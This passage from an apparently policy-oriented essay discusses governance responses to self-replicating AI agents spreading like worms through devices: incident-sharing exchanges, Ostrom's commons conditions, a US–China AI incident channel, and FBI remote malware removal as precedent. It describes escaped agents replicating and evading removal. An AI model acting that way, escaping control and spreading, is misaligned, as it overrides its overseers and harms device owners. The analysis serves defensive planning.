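In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement to exchange information about threats and weaknesses. But its members don't include Alibaba or Z.ai, whose open-weight models did best in the replication tests.

The other gap is that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared infrastructure. A stock exchange can suspend trading because every trade passes through its systems, but a worm crosses the networks of thousands of providers. Reid and colleagues say the parts of a solution, including stock-market halts and CERT-style coordination, are well understood. But operators have no forum for agreeing on joint action and no legal cover for taking it. It is unclear, for example, who would be liable if an operator stopped a service that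 many businesses relied on.

Existing law only partly supports shared monitoring and joint response. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats, but it doesn't authorise them to shut down other people's machines. Congress let the Act lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025.

A halt can also be the wrong response. If a model library suspended downloads of a popular model for a day, it would interrupt many legitimate businesses but hardly slow a worm that carries its own copy of the weights. Agreeing in advance on which halts would work against which agents might be more valuable than giving someone the power to stop everything. Reid and colleagues add that such arrangements are easier to build now than they would be once large numbers of agents depend on systems without them.

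### Who would keep contributing

Companies will be tempted to read other members' warnings and keep quiet about their own incidents. Törnberg proposes to address this kind of free riding through reciprocity, making access to a shared benefit depend on contributing to it. In Törnberg's example of scientific journals, the people running AI research agents would earn credits for reviewing other work and spend them on submitting their own. The same rule could apply to an exchange of incident reports.

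Suppose the warnings are worth $100,000 a year to a company, and reporting an incident would cost it $20,000 in staff time and embarrassment. If the company gets the warnings whether or not it reports, silence saves it $20,000. If companies caught hiding an incident lose the warnings, silence could cost it $100,000. But with a 10% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is only $10,000, so the company still does better by keeping quiet. Reporting would save it money only if the chance of discovery exceeded 20%.

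Törnberg acknowledges that credit systems can encourage superficial contributions, collusion and barriers to newcomers, and suggests that reviewers' work should itself be reviewed. An exchange that rewarded the number of reports might likewise receive thousands of trivial ones. Excluding free riders is also riskier for an exchange than for a journal. The journal loses one manuscript, but a company cut off from warnings is more likely to get infected and attack other members. The exchange should therefore give basic warnings to everyone and reserve extras, such as raw data or help from its analysts, for members who contribute.

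Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources offers a way to judge whether such an arrangement would last. *Governing the Commons* (1990) compared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that communities managed themselves, some for centuries, and found eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet. The table applies these conditions to a reciprocal exchange among companies and to the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026.

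| Ostrom's condition | Exchange among companies | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Yes, if companies sign up | Yes |
| Costs in line with benefits, and rules that suit local conditions | Possible with credits for useful reports | Unknown |
| Members can help change the rules | Yes, though device owners aren't members | Yes, for the two governments |
| Someone checks whether members comply | Hard, because companies can hide incidents | Harder, because rivals guard their secrets |
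| Penalties that start small and increase | Loss of extras, then expulsion | None made public |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | An arbitrator could do it | None made public |
| Outside authorities respect the members' right to organise | Depends on competition and privacy law | Yes |
| Small groups nested inside larger ones | National teams could feed into FIRST | Not yet |

Checking compliance is the weakest point of the company exchange. Farmers who share a canal can see when a neighbour takes too much water, but an escaped agent may leave no sign that outsiders recognise. Independent auditors with access to companies' logs would help, as would rewards for employees who report a cover-up. Without these measures, the exchange might keep its members but receive few reports of the incidents that matter most.

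By the same standard, the Conficker Working Group's struggles aren't surprising. Its members knew and trusted one another, but the group had little money and no power over the owners of infected machines. CERT lasted mainly because a government paid for it, so it didn't have to solve the free-rider problem.

Ostrom's conditions may also be too optimistic here. The communities in those studies had about 50 to 15,000 people, who depended on the resource and expected to deal with each other for years. An exchange among a few dozen AI companies and internet providers resembles these cases, but the owners of two million TV boxes are not such a community. It makes more sense for their internet providers to join on their behalf than to expect the owners to organise themselves.

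### Cooperation between states

Worms cross borders in seconds, so national response teams need counterparts abroad. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, requires each of its roughly 80 parties to keep a contact point that other parties can reach at any hour. The United States and most of Europe belong to it, but China and Russia don't.

China's absence matters a great deal for replicating agents, because Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models and cheap TV boxes. On September 25 and 26, 2026, after a summit in Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents. Their statements nearly match, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to hold talks on AI risks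 and benefits in November, and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

There is no public evidence yet that the channel works. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each government should be able to alert the other quickly when one of its country's models is involved in a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of November 17, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

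These details will decide whether the channel is useful against a worm. Alerts need a threshold, because serious warnings would be easy to miss if a government reported every compromised TV box. Alerts also have to reach someone who can act on them. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach went unread for about 36 hours, long enough for some of Zhou and Freeman's devices to start running a model.

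A working phone line doesn't help if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Governments may be especially reluctant to share technical details about a worm, because a recipient who learns which flaw it exploits could use that flaw for spying before anyone patches it. They might also fear that admitting an escape would invite blame or sanctions.

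*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, the title of a commentary by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), is sensible advice. By exchanging regular messages about minor incidents, each side would learn whom to call and how much to trust what it hears. A joint exercise with a harmless worm on an isolated network would test their cooperation better than another statement. FIRST's technical teams could also handle much of the early cooperation, since they don't need a president's approval to exchange a worm's fingerprint.

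### Deleting malware from private machines

If owners won't or can't clean their machines, the remaining option is for someone else to do it. The FBI has done this several times without asking the owners first, so its operations are the best precedent for removing an AI worm.

In January 2024, the FBI announced that it had deleted malware from hundreds of American home and small-office routers. Hackers backed by the Chinese government had been using the routers to hide attacks on critical infrastructure. Most of the routers no longer received security updates from their makers. The FBI also changed settings to stop the hackers from reconnecting, but restarting a router undid the changes and left it open to reinfection.

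A year later, the FBI announced that it had removed PlugX, spying software also linked to China, from 4,258 American computers and networks. The version it removed could spread by itself through USB drives, and its operators seem to have lost interest in many of the machines. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia had bought, for $7, the internet address from which this version received commands. Sekoia found that it could command the software to delete itself, but left each country to decide whether to allow this there. American judges issued nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. The FBI tested the command beforehand and had internet providers notify the owners afterwards.

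The case for these operations rests mainly on the harm that infected machines do to others. It is harder to show that the operations are necessary, because the state should first try something less intrusive. It could ask the owners, but judging by the Conficker figures, many would probably never respond, and a public appeal might warn the hackers. It could also have internet providers isolate the machines, which leaves the owners' files untouched but may also cut off a household's phone or alarm system. The state could reasonably notify owners first, then isolate machines that remain infected, and delete the malware only where isolation would fail or do more damage than deletion.

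The FBI said it did not collect the contents of the machines in either operation. The owners have to take this largely on trust, and so does the judge, who hears only from the government before granting the warrant. Both could check the claim if the FBI published the code afterwards and let an independent expert inspect it.

A small error rate can also harm many people. If the delete command had broken one machine in 1,000, the PlugX operation would have damaged about four. At the same rate, an operation on two million devices would break 2,000, and some might be in hospitals. Testing reduces this risk, but nobody can test every combination of hardware and software. A state that breaks a few machines to protect everyone else should pay for them, much as Nozick thought a community should compensate people whom its safety rules disadvantage.

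The FBI's legal authority to delete malware remotely comes from a rule of criminal procedure that changed in 2016. The rule lets one judge authorise a remote search of hacked computers in five or more court districts, if investigators make reasonable efforts to notify the owners. It covers searches and seizures, so the government has to treat deleting malware as a seizure. The rule also has little collective consent behind it, because the Supreme Court adopted the change and it took effect when Congress did not block it. A statute specifying when officials may delete software, and who pays for mistakes, would be a better basis for operations on the scale of an AI outbreak. It still couldn't authorise deletion on machines abroad, which is why Sekoia left the choice to each country.

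An AI worm would make nearly all of this harder. PlugX took commands from whoever controlled one address, but an agent that runs its own model may have no delete command. Officials would have to enter each device some other way, perhaps through the same flaw the worm used, and deal with an agent that had adapted to that machine. The worm could return unless they also closed the flaw, but closing it would permanently change the owner's device, which needs a stronger justification than deleting an intruder's files.

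Speed is also a problem. The PlugX warrants covered about five months, and a worm that doubled every three days would have run out of machines to infect in that time. Courts could approve standard procedures in advance, so that a judge would only have to confirm that a particular outbreak qualified. This pre-approval should be limited to specific commands. It should not cover a second agent that hunts for copies and repairs machines as it goes, as the Welchia worm did, though responders may be tempted to use one. A judge can assess one tested command that deletes known files, but not everything an agent might decide to do on a stranger's computer.
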